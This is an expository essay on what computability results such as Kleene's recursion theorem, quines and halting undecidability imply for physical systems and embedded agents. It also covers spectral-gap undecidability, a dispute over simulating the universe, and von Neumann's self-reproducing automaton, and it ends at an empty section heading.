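# Self-descriptions in physical systems and embedded agents: what Turing-computability results do and do not settle

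## What computability theory proves about programs and their own descriptions

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. It dates from the 1930s, and from early on it dealt with procedures that operate on descriptions of procedures, including their own. Two of its results bear directly on machines that hold descriptions of themselves. The first is that a program can contain and use its own complete text. The second is that no program correctly answers certain questions about all programs, the best known being whether a given run ever stops.

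A self-description is a string or structure, stored in a system, that describes either the program the system runs or its full physical state. A computer with its operating system's source code on disk holds a description of its program, but not of everything in its memory at that moment. The theorems concern abstract machines with unlimited time and memory, which physical devices lack. An embedded agent (an agent that is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on) has to fit its self-description inside the system it describes. The theorems' implications for such systems depend on their exact assumptions, and people have drawn many conclusions from the theorems that the proofs do not support.

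### Machines, programs and indices

The standard mathematical model of a procedure is the Turing machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a typical definition, in which the machine has an infinite tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a control unit with finitely many states. A finite list of rules determines the machine's behavior. Each rule has the form (q, s, a, q′), which means that in state q, scanning symbol s, the machine performs action a (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and goes into state q′. The input is a string of 0s and 1s on the tape at the start. Some runs never halt, but if the machine reaches a state and symbol that no rule covers, it halts, and the string then under the head is the output.

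A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. Because a machine may run forever on some inputs, a computable function may be partial, with no value for those inputs; a function with a value for every input is total. Python, the lambda calculus and many other systems compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis is that these are also exactly the functions a person could compute by following fixed rules. The physical Church-Turing thesis makes the further claim that this class bounds what physical systems can compute.

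A machine's finite list of rules can be encoded as a finite string of bits. If all the strings that encode machines are numbered in a fixed order, each machine has a program index, a number that names it under that coding. A mechanical procedure can recover the rules from the index. Here, run(p, x) denotes the output of program p on input x, and run(p, a, x) denotes the output when p takes two inputs. (Textbooks use φ with the index as a subscript.) An equation between two such expressions means that both sides have the same value or that neither has one.

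A universal machine takes any p and x as input and computes run(p, x). It decodes the rules of p onto one part of its tape and carries them out on a copy of p's tape on another part. It treats programs as ordinary data, and a program can receive its own index as input.

### Questions that no program answers

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the usual proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper. Turing proved that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, which is very nearly the same problem. The textbook proof appears in Kleene's 1952 book.

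Suppose there were a program H that always halts, and that outputs 1 on (p, x) if run(p, x) halts and 0 if it does not. We could then write a program D that, on input p, computes H(p, p), loops forever if the result is 1, and halts if it is 0. Since D is a program, it has an index d. On input d, D halts exactly when H(d, d) = 0, which is exactly when D does not halt on d. This is a contradiction, and since the rest of D is trivial to write, H cannot exist.

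The proof shows that no single program is right about every pair. For any given p and x, though, either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Large classes of programs are also easy to decide. For example, a program without loops or jumps always halts. Anyone who waits long enough will see a halting run halt, and Hamkins and Nenu add that an observer can also recognise a run that has entered a repeating cycle. The difficult cases are runs that neither halt nor repeat, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that may not exist.

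Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether they have a given non-trivial extensional property. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, works through the property of always returning zero. Given a program p and an input x, one can write a program P that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then outputs 0. P returns zero on every input if p halts on x, and never returns anything otherwise. A test for "always returns zero" would therefore decide whether p halts on x, which no general test can do. For the same reason, no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program correctly adds two numbers.

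Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a given character, which a simple scan settles. It also does not cover questions with a time limit, such as whether p halts on x within t steps. Running p on x for t steps answers this. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, takes the decidability of that question as an axiom that any sensible measure of running time satisfies. Many questions about physical devices have such a limit.

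### The recursion theorem

The permissive result rests on a humble operation, which is to fix one of a program's inputs in advance. For any two-input program p and any value a there is a one-input program s(p, a) that behaves as p does with a in the first place:

run(s(p, a), x) = run(p, a, x)

The function s is computable and total. This is the s-m-n theorem, named after Kleene's notation for the numbers of inputs involved. Computing s only requires editing the program's text. In Jones's version, s deletes the instruction in p that reads the first input and inserts one that sets the same variable to the constant a. Since this doesn't involve running p, s returns a result even when the program it produces will never halt.

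Kleene published the recursion theorem in 1938 (many books call it the second recursion theorem, to separate it from another of Kleene's). For every computable function f(e, x), total or partial, there is a program e such that for all x

run(e, x) = f(e, x)

One can think of f as a specification that may refer to the index of the program still to be written. The theorem is that some program meets this specification.

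For the proof, look at f(s(u, u), x) as a function of u and x. It is computable, because f and s are. Let v be an index of a program that computes it, so that run(v, u, x) = f(s(u, u), x), and put e = s(v, v). Then

run(e, x) = run(s(v, v), x) = run(v, v, x) = f(s(v, v), x) = f(e, x)

The second step follows from the s-m-n theorem, and the third from the choice of v, with u set to v. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, concedes that the proof "has always seemed too short and tricky". In words, s(u, u) is program u with its own text built in. Given any text u, program v computes the text of s(u, u) and passes it to f. When v's own text is built into v, the resulting program, s(v, v), therefore computes its own text and passes that to f.

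The recursion theorem's proof resembles the halting proof in that both feed a program its own index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) quotes Robert Soare's description of the theorem as "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails". In the halting proof, H must output 1 or 0 and D does the reverse, and this contradiction shows that H cannot exist. In the recursion theorem, a run may also have no output, so a program can satisfy some specifications that look impossible. For example, f(e, x) = run(e, x) + 1 calls for a program whose output is one more than its own output. The theorem supplies a program e for which run(e, x) = run(e, x) + 1. This program never halts, so neither side of the equation has a value.

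Jones points out that the proof needs only an indexing of the computable functions and the function s, not a universal machine. Jones's construction uses a toy language called TINY, which has assignments and a few list operations but no tests or loops. Every TINY program runs in constant time. So a program does not need general computing power to produce its own text, though it typically needs a universal machine as a subroutine to run that text.

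In Hartley Rogers's form of the theorem, which is common in textbooks, for every total computable function h from programs to programs, there is a program e that computes the same function as h(e). This follows from Kleene's form with f(e, x) = run(h(e), x). The programs e and h(e) behave the same but may be different programs. For example, Higuchi notes that h(n) = n + 1 changes every number, yet some program e computes the same function as program e + 1.

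### A program that prints itself

The recursion theorem, applied to f(e, x) = e, yields a program that outputs its own index on every input. Programmers call a program that prints its own source text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quines can seem impossible because the obvious way to write one, a print command followed by the whole program in quotation marks, fails. The quotation would have to contain the print command and a copy of the quotation itself, and no finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus something more.

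The way out is to build the program from two parts, A and B, and to write B first.

B reads a string t from the tape, computes the text of the simplest program that writes t on a blank tape, and prints that text followed by t. Nothing in B refers to A, so B can be written first. A is then the simplest program that writes the text of B on the tape, and the complete program is A followed by B. When it runs, A writes the text of B. B reads that text and computes the text of the simplest program that writes it, which is A. B then prints the text of A followed by the text of B, which together are the text of the whole program.

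There is no regress because the two parts hold each other in different ways. A contains a quotation of B. B contains only a recipe for reconstructing A from what A leaves behind, and the recipe was complete before A existed. The full text never sits inside the program as a quotation. It comes into being during the run. The same design fits on one line of Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

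The assignment corresponds to A and the print command to B. The quoted string is a template for the whole line, with %r marking where the string belongs. The expression s % s replaces %r with the string in quotation marks and %% with a single %. Higuchi gives a quine of this design and notes that it produces its text without opening its source file.

The proof of the recursion theorem has the same two parts. The program e = s(v, v) first sets a variable to the quoted text of v, as A does. It then runs the body of v, which computes s(v, v) from the quotation, as B does. Jones writes out the code in full. Its opening segment assigns the text of the entire program, including the segment itself, to a variable, and the program can then do anything computable with that text. One of Jones's examples outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. None of this requires a convenient modern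 language, since Moschovakis proves that for any alphabet of at least three symbols, there is a Turing machine that writes out its own description when started on a blank tape. John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is the physical counterpart.

### Having the text and answering questions about it

Writers on the halting problem often present it as a limit on self-knowledge, and Hamkins and Nenu collect several examples. Scott Aaronson describes the proof as formalising an old argument for "why you can never have perfect introspection", and Douglas Hofstadter connects Turing's work with the absurdities that follow from trying to understand oneself. Hamkins and Nenu observe that Turing's paper contains no such remarks.

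The word "introspection" covers both having one's own text and being able to answer questions about it. The recursion theorem shows that a program can have its own complete and exact text. It can then measure its own length, search itself for a given instruction, or simulate a thousand steps of its own run on some other input. The undecidability theorems rule out a single method that answers certain questions, such as whether a program halts, correctly for all programs. They do not imply that a program must be wrong or silent about its own halting. Let f(e, x) be the sentence "program e halts on every input". By the recursion theorem, there is a program that, on every input, prints this sentence about itself and stops, so the sentence is true. The program is right because its author built it that way, and it has no general test for halting.

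The recursion theorem can be used to prove undecidability results. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, summarizes the theorem informally as "A program can have access to its own description" and then uses that access to prove one such result. Suppose a program H could decide whether any given machine accepts any given input. Then one could build a machine N that obtains its own text, runs H on that text and its current input x, and does the opposite of what H outputs. H would then be wrong about whether N accepts x. The recursion theorem guarantees that N can obtain its own text, so H cannot exist.

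*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives Rice's theorem in the same way. Suppose some program decided a non-trivial extensional property. Let p be a program with the property and q a program without it. Then the function h that sends every program with the property to q, and every other program to p, would be computable. By Rogers's form of the recursion theorem, some program e computes the same function as h(e). But exactly one of e and h(e) has the property, which is a contradiction, because two programs that compute the same function must either both have an extensional property or both lack it.

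A program's complete text can also fail to help it predict its own output. Jones considers the specification f(e, x) = run(e, x), under which a program obtains its own text and runs it on its current input. This requires only that run(e, x) = run(e, x), which every program satisfies, and the program that Kleene's construction produces loops forever.

### What the theorems leave unspecified

Classical computability theory leaves out running time and program size, and Jones's paper is largely an attempt to restore them. Programs built with the recursion theorem assemble their own text before they read the input. In Jones's experiments with a small register language called 1#, this set-up phase took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps even when p, the program that computes f, was small. The experiments used a shortcut due to Lawrence Moss; Kleene's original construction was about twice as slow.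 Programs that go on to run their own text can be much slower still. In 1989 Jones and three co-authors used the theorem to compute the factorial of n, and the universal program ended up interpreting itself n levels deep, so the running time grew exponentially with n rather than linearly, as one would expect.

The recursion theorem also places no limit on memory. The program e can be any length, and in Jones's explicit construction the working code appears twice, once as instructions and once inside the quotation. The undecidability of halting depends even more on unlimited memory, because a run that neither halts nor repeats a configuration needs ever more tape. The recursion theorem supplies a description only of the program, not of the running machine's full state, which includes working memory that changes at every step.

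An index names a program only under a fixed coding. If we renumber the programs, a machine that used to print its own number may now print another machine's. The recursion theorem holds for every acceptable numbering, roughly one that has a universal program and a function s, and Rogers proved that a computable translation connects any two of these. The choice among them therefore doesn't affect the mathematics, but we still have to make it, and a program's "own text" always means its text under some convention. The theorem also doesn't involve hardware. In the equation run(e, x) = f(e, x), run is a mathematical function, so the equation holds whether or not any computer runs program e.

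Finally, the equation doesn't specify where the program got its text. In Kleene's construction, the program's author supplies it by working out s(v, v) beforehand, and the program later recovers its text by a calculation that never examines the machine it is running on. If someone adds a comment to the end of the Python line above, the line still prints the old text, without the comment. The 1989 group tried another way to speed up its factorials. It added to the language a constant whose value is the text of the program currently running, which the interpreter already has. The factorial program then ran in linear time, although every program in the language now had the overhead of interpretation. A text that comes from the interpreter stays correct when someone edits the program. Both designs satisfy run(e, x) = f(e, x), so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't help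 a program that is already running without its text, because the construction starts from p and produces a different program, e.

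## What must be added before a theorem about Turing machines applies to a physical system

The theorem that no Turing machine can decide halting in general is about abstract machines. Applying it to a physical system requires bridging premises, which are assumptions about the system that connect it with those machines. People often skip these premises when they conclude from the theorem that a computer can never predict whether it will finish, or that nobody could simulate the universe.

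*Computing over the Reals*, an article on the foundations of scientific computing, gives an example. No Turing machine can solve every Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation whose solutions must be whole numbers), so no ordinary computer can either. To conclude that no physical device can, one must also assume that physical devices can compute only what Turing machines can.

Written out in full, the inference from "no Turing machine can decide X" to "no physical system can do Y" has four premises:

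1. A Turing machine can compute the evolution of the system that is supposed to do Y.
2. The system that Y is about can run any program, with as much memory as the program needs.
3. Y covers all programs, rather than one program or a class with a bound on time or memory.
4. Doing Y requires deciding X.

The premise that the predictor evolves computably limits what it can predict, while the premise that the predicted system can run any program makes that system hard to predict. When a device tries to predict itself, both premises are about the same device. Some conclusions need fewer premises. For example, a finite device cannot answer halting questions about all abstract programs, because most programs are too long for it to read.

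### The physical Church-Turing thesis and its reverse

The original Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can work out by following fixed rules. Christopher Timpson points out in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* that people often conflate it with the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that physical systems can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can. The physical thesis combines two claims, that physical systems can compute no more than Turing machines and that they can compute as much. Wolpert (2024) gives each a separate formal definition in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*.

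In Wolpert's framework, a universe consists of a computer and its environment. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe after t steps if the environment starts in state w and the computer in state n. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds for this universe if g is a computable function. The reverse physical Church-Turing thesis holds if, for every program k and input y on which k halts, some starting state leads to the computer's memory containing the output, run(k, y). A memory that already contains the output would satisfy this definition. In Wolpert's stricter "pristine" version, the computer starts with k and the environment with y, which is closer to what people mean by running a program. Neither version requires that anyone be able to prepare the starting state. When a physical system counts as running a program at all is a separate and disputed question.

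Neither thesis implies the other. A traffic light that cycles through three states satisfies the physical Church-Turing thesis because its evolution is computable, but it fails the reverse thesis because it cannot be set up to add two large numbers. Wolpert's example is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A universe would satisfy the reverse thesis but not the physical Church-Turing thesis if it contained ordinary computers with unlimited memory and a box that answered every halting question correctly. The computers could run every program, but no Turing machine could compute what the box would display.

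There is also an "extended" thesis about speed. In the version in *Computing over the Reals*, if a physical system computes a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time T^c for some constant c. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* says a claim of this kind may be false, but defends more modest theses about what machines can compute at all. Arguments from undecidability don't depend on the claim about speed.

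### Whether physical evolution is computable

If physics is computable in a suitable sense, the original Church-Turing thesis follows. Szudzik (2012) reconstructs Robert Rosen's argument for this in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* Rosen supposed that whole numbers can label the states of any physical system, that a Turing machine can compute the state at each whole-number time from the starting state, and that it can compute every measurable quantity from the state. If people can reliably calculate a function with some physical system, whether a machine or a person with a pencil, they can observe the input, the output and a sign that the calculation is over. A Turing machine can then compute the same function by searching for a state that shows the given input, computing the later states until the sign appears, and reading off the output.

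Rosen's hypothesis amounts to the claim that the universe is discrete, deterministic and computable. Szudzik concludes that the universe as physicists currently describe it does not seem to fit this description. Physics could still be computable if it is continuous, however. Georg Kreisel proposed that it is both, in the sense that a Turing machine can calculate each predicted quantity to any desired precision from sufficiently precise measurements. Roger Penrose has speculated that physics is not computable, but Szudzik reports that nobody has found experimental evidence for this.

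Randomness also conflicts with Rosen's hypothesis, though it does not make a more powerful computer possible. Szudzik imagines a noisy detector that shows 0 or 1 at each tick, with every history possible. Some are sequences that no Turing machine could generate. But the detector can't reliably calculate any particular one, because a second run may give different digits.

The computability premise would fail if nature allowed hypercomputation, the computation of functions that no Turing machine computes. A standard thought experiment is the Zeno machine, which Bédard describes as performing one operation in half a unit of time, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth and so on, so that it completes infinitely many within one unit. Such a machine could decide whether a program halts by running it, making a mark if it stops, and checking for the mark when the unit is up. One obstacle to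 building it is energy. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a bound that Krauss and Starkman use in *Universal Limits on Computation*. Each step of a Zeno machine takes half as long as the one before, so the energy it needs doubles with each step and eventually exceeds any finite supply.

As *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes, the claim that machines compute only what Turing machines compute is clearly false if "machine" includes any machine one can imagine. The claim is worth taking seriously only for machines that obey the actual laws of physics.

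Those laws don't obviously settle the matter. Standard quantum computers compute only Turing-computable functions, though sometimes much faster. But the physicist Michael Nielsen described quantum measurements and evolutions that the formalism allows and that would compute more than a Turing machine can, if anyone could carry them out. Because the Church-Turing thesis is so well entrenched, Nielsen inferred that only some of the measurements the formalism describes are physically possible. Timpson rejects this inference in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*. The thesis is well entrenched because of facts about what people can calculate by following rules, so it gives no reason to rule out a physical process.

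Even a process that no Turing machine could simulate might be useless for computing. Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* gives the example of a mineral rod whose length, in binary, is a sequence that no Turing machine can produce. Measuring the rod more and more precisely yields the digits, so the physical Church-Turing thesis is false in that world. But the digits don't answer a mathematical question unless someone has reason to believe that they encode its answers. If other rods of the same mineral have the same length, measuring one helps to predict the rest, which Ord counts as harnessing the process physically but not mathematically. Deciding halting with a physical device would require both a non-computable process and good reason to believe that its outputs are the halting answers.

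### Memory without limit

No device with a fixed amount of memory can run every program. Wolpert models a universal physical computer as a laptop to which someone can add a finite amount of memory whenever it runs short, as often as necessary. The memory is finite at each moment, but no fixed limit covers all runs.

The actual universe probably could not keep supplying the memory. Seth Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits so far (or on about 10^120 bits, counting gravitation). Krauss and Starkman obtain a comparable figure for the future of a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, in which any computer can perform only finitely many further operations. The reverse thesis, taken strictly, is false of such a universe, because some halting runs are too long for anything in it to complete.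 Wolpert accepts that cosmology may rule the thesis out and suggests that results based on it could still hold approximately.

Builders of "universal" machines set this limit aside. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (Gahler, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemistry robot programmed to act as a Turing machine. A row of eight vials is the tape, and each vial is empty or holds an orange, blue or green liquid. A second row of eight marks the position of the head, and two more vials record the machine's internal state. Pumps move the liquids and a camera reads the colours. The robot ran a three-state program that writes six 1s in a row on a blank tape, and another that adds 5 and 3 in binary. Gahler and colleagues argue that the robot's programming language can express any Turing machine, but they accept that the apparatus is finite. With a given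 table of rules, the vials allow at most 4^8 × 8 × 4^2 = 8,388,608 configurations, the same number as 23 bits of memory.

### Halting for a machine with finite memory

Consider a closed, deterministic machine with n bits of memory. "Closed" means that nothing enters from outside during the run, and the n bits include everything that affects the next step, such as the machine's place in its program. The machine has 2^n possible states. If it is still running after 2^n steps, its history contains 2^n + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice. Because the machine is deterministic, it does the same thing after each visit to that state, and so it repeats the same cycle forever. The machine therefore halts within 2^n steps or never halts.

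A larger machine can determine whether an n-bit machine ever halts. It simulates the smaller machine, counts the steps, and outputs "never" if the count reaches 2^n without a halt. For this it needs n bits for the simulated state, n + 1 bits for the counter, and room for the smaller machine's rules and its own program. It doesn't need a list of the states already visited, which could take 2^n bits. An n-bit machine can't apply this method to itself, because the simulated state alone would fill its memory.

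| Memory of the small machine | Possible states | Time to simulate 2^n steps at a billion per second | Bits for simulated state and counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 1,024 | about a microsecond | 21 |
| n = 23 (the vials) | 8,388,608 | about 8 milliseconds | 47 |
| n = 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^73 years | 601 |

With 10 bits, a patient person could do the whole check on paper. With 300 bits, the small machine has about twice as many states as Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the matter of the universe, but the decider would still need only 601 bits, or about 75 bytes, for the state and the counter. The problem is time, since at 400 bits the check would take about 2.6 × 10^120 steps, more than the number of operations the universe can have performed in its history. An ordinary laptop has more than 10^10 bits.

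A problem is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer, however long that takes. Halting is decidable for finite machines, because one can run the machine until it halts or repeats a state, but this general method takes far too long for nearly all of them. Particular machines may still be easy to predict. A 300-bit counter that subtracts one at each step and stops at zero will obviously stop, even though it may pass through 10^90 states first. Software tools called termination provers exploit such regularities, and one of them, T2, can prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. For real hardware, then, the difficulty of predicting a halt lies in the amount of computation required. The halting theorem doesn't address that amount, and whether a shortcut exists depends on the program.

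### One program or all of them

The theorem also does not apply to the question of whether a single device running one program on one input halts, because the answer is a fixed yes or no, and some trivial program prints it correctly. Undecidability arises only when one method has to be right in infinitely many cases. AIXI, an idealised learning agent, is uncomputable for a related reason, since its definition ranges over all programs.

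Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, applies the distinction to an agent that learns a rule by querying a teacher, and asks when the agent can do without the teacher and still be right on every future input. Suppose the rule is one of two known programs, each of which answers yes or no to every input. The agent needs a finite set of test inputs such that, if the two programs agree on the set, they agree everywhere. A suitable set always exists. If the programs differ somewhere, one input on which they differ is enough, and if they never differ, the empty set works. But no program can produce a suitable set for every such pair, because it could then be used to decide whether any two such programs compute the same function, which is undecidable. If the two programs are guaranteed to differ, a program can produce a suitable set by searching through the inputs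 until it finds one on which they differ.

### Undecidable properties of idealised materials

Physics has its own undecidability theorems. The best known concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a quantum system's two lowest energy levels. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperature depends on this gap. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) studies square grids of L by L identical particles, where only nearest neighbours interact and the interactions are the same everywhere. Three finite matrices are enough to describe such a material. The material is gapped if, for all sufficiently large L, it has a unique lowest-energy state and a gap above some fixed positive value, and gapless if the energies above the lowest become a continuum as L goes to infinity.

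For every positive whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a material that is gapped if a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it does not. The matrices that describe its interactions contain the digits of n. Along a line of particles, the lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation that reads off n and then runs the universal machine on it. If the computation halts, the energy of that state is slightly higher. One such increase would make no difference in an infinite material, so the construction adds a never-repeating pattern of tiles that contains ever larger squares. Each square has its own copy of the computation, with a longer tape in larger squares. If the machine halts, every sufficiently large square contributes extra energy, and the total grows with the area of the grid.

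Here the unlimited memory is the infinite grid, and the range over all programs is the infinite list of materials. Cubitt and colleagues state that algorithmic undecidability "always concerns infinite families of systems". For one grid of a given size, finding the gap is a finite calculation, though possibly an enormous one. Extrapolating from finite grids does not work in general, because some of the materials look gapless up to a certain size and then suddenly acquire a gap, and no algorithm can compute that size from the matrices.

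The materials are also highly artificial, and Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether the result would survive small changes to them. A later version of the theorem, about one-dimensional chains of particles, does not survive one such change. In the chain, marker particles separate segments that each hold a copy of the computation. The energy of a marker exactly cancels part of the energy of a segment, leaving a tiny energy bonus that shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add an arbitrarily small energy ε to every marker. In long segments ε outweighs the bonus, so a program that halts late no longer affects the gap. Computing the lowest energies of chains up to a certain critical length is then enough to decide whether there is a gap. No laboratory could tune a material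 exactly enough to exclude such an ε, so this particular family gives little reason to expect undecidable behavior in real matter. The two-dimensional construction depends on the more rigid pattern of tiles, and whether it is similarly fragile is an open question.

The problem remains undecidable when the gap is defined directly for an infinite chain instead of as a limit of finite ones. According to *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026), an algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to the gap, but no general algorithm can compute lower bounds that converge to it. The proof again uses a computable family of systems, one for each input to a universal machine.

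A property of a single material may also be impossible to prove from given axioms. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) considers whether a material on a square grid is frustration-free, meaning that at every grid size some state minimises all the local interactions at once. Let d be the number of basic states of each particle. Shiraishi proves that for each d there is a cutoff size L(d) such that any material that meets this condition at that size meets it at every size, so one finite check decides the question for each d. The corresponding cutoff for n-bit machines is 2^n steps, which is trivial to compute, but no algorithm computes a valid L(d) for every d.

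Shiraishi also constructs an explicit material that encodes a search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. The material is frustration-free if and only if the search never succeeds. If ZFC is consistent, the material is frustration-free, but ZFC can't prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. The question still has a single yes-or-no answer, which follows from ZFC plus the assumption that ZFC is consistent. Unprovability is relative to a choice of axioms, whereas the halting theorem shows that no algorithm can decide every case.

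### A dispute about simulating the universe

The premise that doing Y requires deciding X can be false in everyday computing. An operating system can ensure that every process ends by stopping each one after ten seconds, without determining which ones would have ended by themselves. A dispute about whether the universe could be a computer simulation depends on whether the same premise is true.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that a purely computational theory of everything can't be complete. The paper treats such a theory as a formal system, with axioms and mechanical rules of inference, from which spacetime emerges. If the system is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that its language contains true statements it can't prove, and Tarski's theorem implies that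 it can't define truth for that language. The paper also cites a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's as showing that the system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. That is too strong, since the system can prove "A or not A" however complex A is. Chaitin's theorem limits which statements about complexity a system can prove.

Faizal and colleagues assert, without deriving it, that the unprovable truths include physical facts, such as facts about the microscopic states of black holes. To account for these truths, they add an external "truth predicate", a non-algorithmic standard of truth that they believe operates in nature. They cite undecidable physical properties, including the spectral gap, as evidence for it. A simulation is an algorithm, so in their view it could reproduce only the computable part of physics and would leave out whatever the truth predicate adds. They conclude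 that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that limits on what a theory can prove are not limits on what a process can carry out. The example is Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Patterns in this game can carry out any Turing machine's computation, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A laptop can nonetheless compute the next generation of any finite pattern by counting neighbours, and this calculation does not depend on the pattern's eventual fate. (On a finite board the fate is decidable as well. A 10-by-10 board has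 2^100 states, about 10^30.)

A lemma of Wolpert's makes clear what a simulation does require. If one universe satisfies the reverse physical Church-Turing thesis and another satisfies the physical Church-Turing thesis, the first can simulate the second. The proof is short. The simulated universe has a computable evolution, so some program computes it, and the simulating universe can run that program. At no point does anyone have to prove or decide every truth about the simulated universe. (Wolpert goes on to prove that a universe can even simulate itself, under slightly stronger assumptions.)

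The dispute is thus over whether simulating a universe requires deciding every truth about it. The Game of Life shows that it does not, so Redden is right to reject the inference. Faizal and colleagues could still be right about the conclusion if their truth predicate affected how the universe moves from one state to the next. The universe's evolution would then be uncomputable, and Redden agrees that such hypercomputation in nature would prevent an algorithmic simulation. But the spectral gap theorem is not evidence of such hypercomputation, because the materials it describes have computable interactions, and a computer with enough memory could simulate any finite piece of them.

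Redden's reply also has a weak step, since it uses the Church-Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown that a hypercomputer is physically realisable. As Timpson argues, that thesis places no restriction on physics. The restriction would have to come from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is an empirical claim. The case for it is that known physical processes seem to be computable, at least approximately, and discovering one that is not could refute it.

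## How a physical system can obtain and store a description of itself

The recursion theorem leaves open how a physical machine comes to hold a description of itself. Either the builder puts in a description of the machine as designed, or the machine inspects itself and records what it finds at the time. In both cases, a description stored inside the machine takes up some of the machine's space, which limits how much the description can cover.

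### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study that proposed self-copying factories on the Moon, reports a common argument that self-copying was impossible: a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

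Von Neumann's answer appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, "muscles" that contract when stimulated, organs that weld or cut, and simple logic elements. It has a tape made of girders, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0. Let φ(X) be a tape that describes a machine X. The body of the self-copying machine has three components:

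- The constructor A takes a tape φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier B takes any tape and turns it into two identical tapes.
- The controller C starts A and B at the right times, and joins or separates the results.

The whole machine is the body A + B + C with the tape φ(A + B + C) attached. It reproduces as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns the tape into two copies.
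2. C starts A, which uses up one copy while building a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new body and cuts the new machine loose.

The new machine has a body and a tape, so it can do the same. The parent has lost its tape, but Burks points out that if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one.

The machine uses the tape's contents twice. The constructor follows them as instructions, and the copier duplicates the marks without interpreting them. With only the constructor, the machine's offspring would have no tape and so could not reproduce, while with only the copier, the machine would produce more tapes but no new machines. Replacing the copier with a tape that describes itself as well as the body would lead to the regress.

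In von Neumann's second model, a machine is a pattern on a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. A full plan of a machine that occupies a rectangle of α by β cells lists the state of each of the αβ cells, together with six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. Von Neumann calculated that, with punctuation, this plan takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 cells but needs a plan of at least 20,012, so the plan does not fit inside the rectangle. A larger rectangle does not help, because it needs a longer plan. Von Neumann's solution is to leave the tape out of the plan, which then describes only the body. A copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length, so the offspring gets its tape without a description of it.

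Von Neumann's design avoids circularity because he specified A, B and C for an arbitrary machine X before letting X be A + B + C. A quine avoids it in the same way.

A built-in description can go out of date. Von Neumann considered adding another device D to the body and a description of D to the tape. If a random change affects the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring has an altered D and passes it on, as with an inherited mutation. But if the change affects D itself, the tape still describes the original D, so the offspring has the original D.

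Von Neumann also thought that machines with too few parts can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines with enough parts (probably millions) can build others at least as complex as themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt his idea of a complexity threshold and his design of a body with a stored description of itself, and they conjecture that an AI system needs this design to keep improving itself. Their proof that the design is necessary assumes that the system gets none of its code from outside and can already make any chosen change to its own source, but they do not show that real systems meet these conditions. They also claim that a language model could describe its own weights (the numbers set by training) only approximately, but a computer can copy stored weights exactly because they are finite strings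 of bits.

### Machines that inspect themselves

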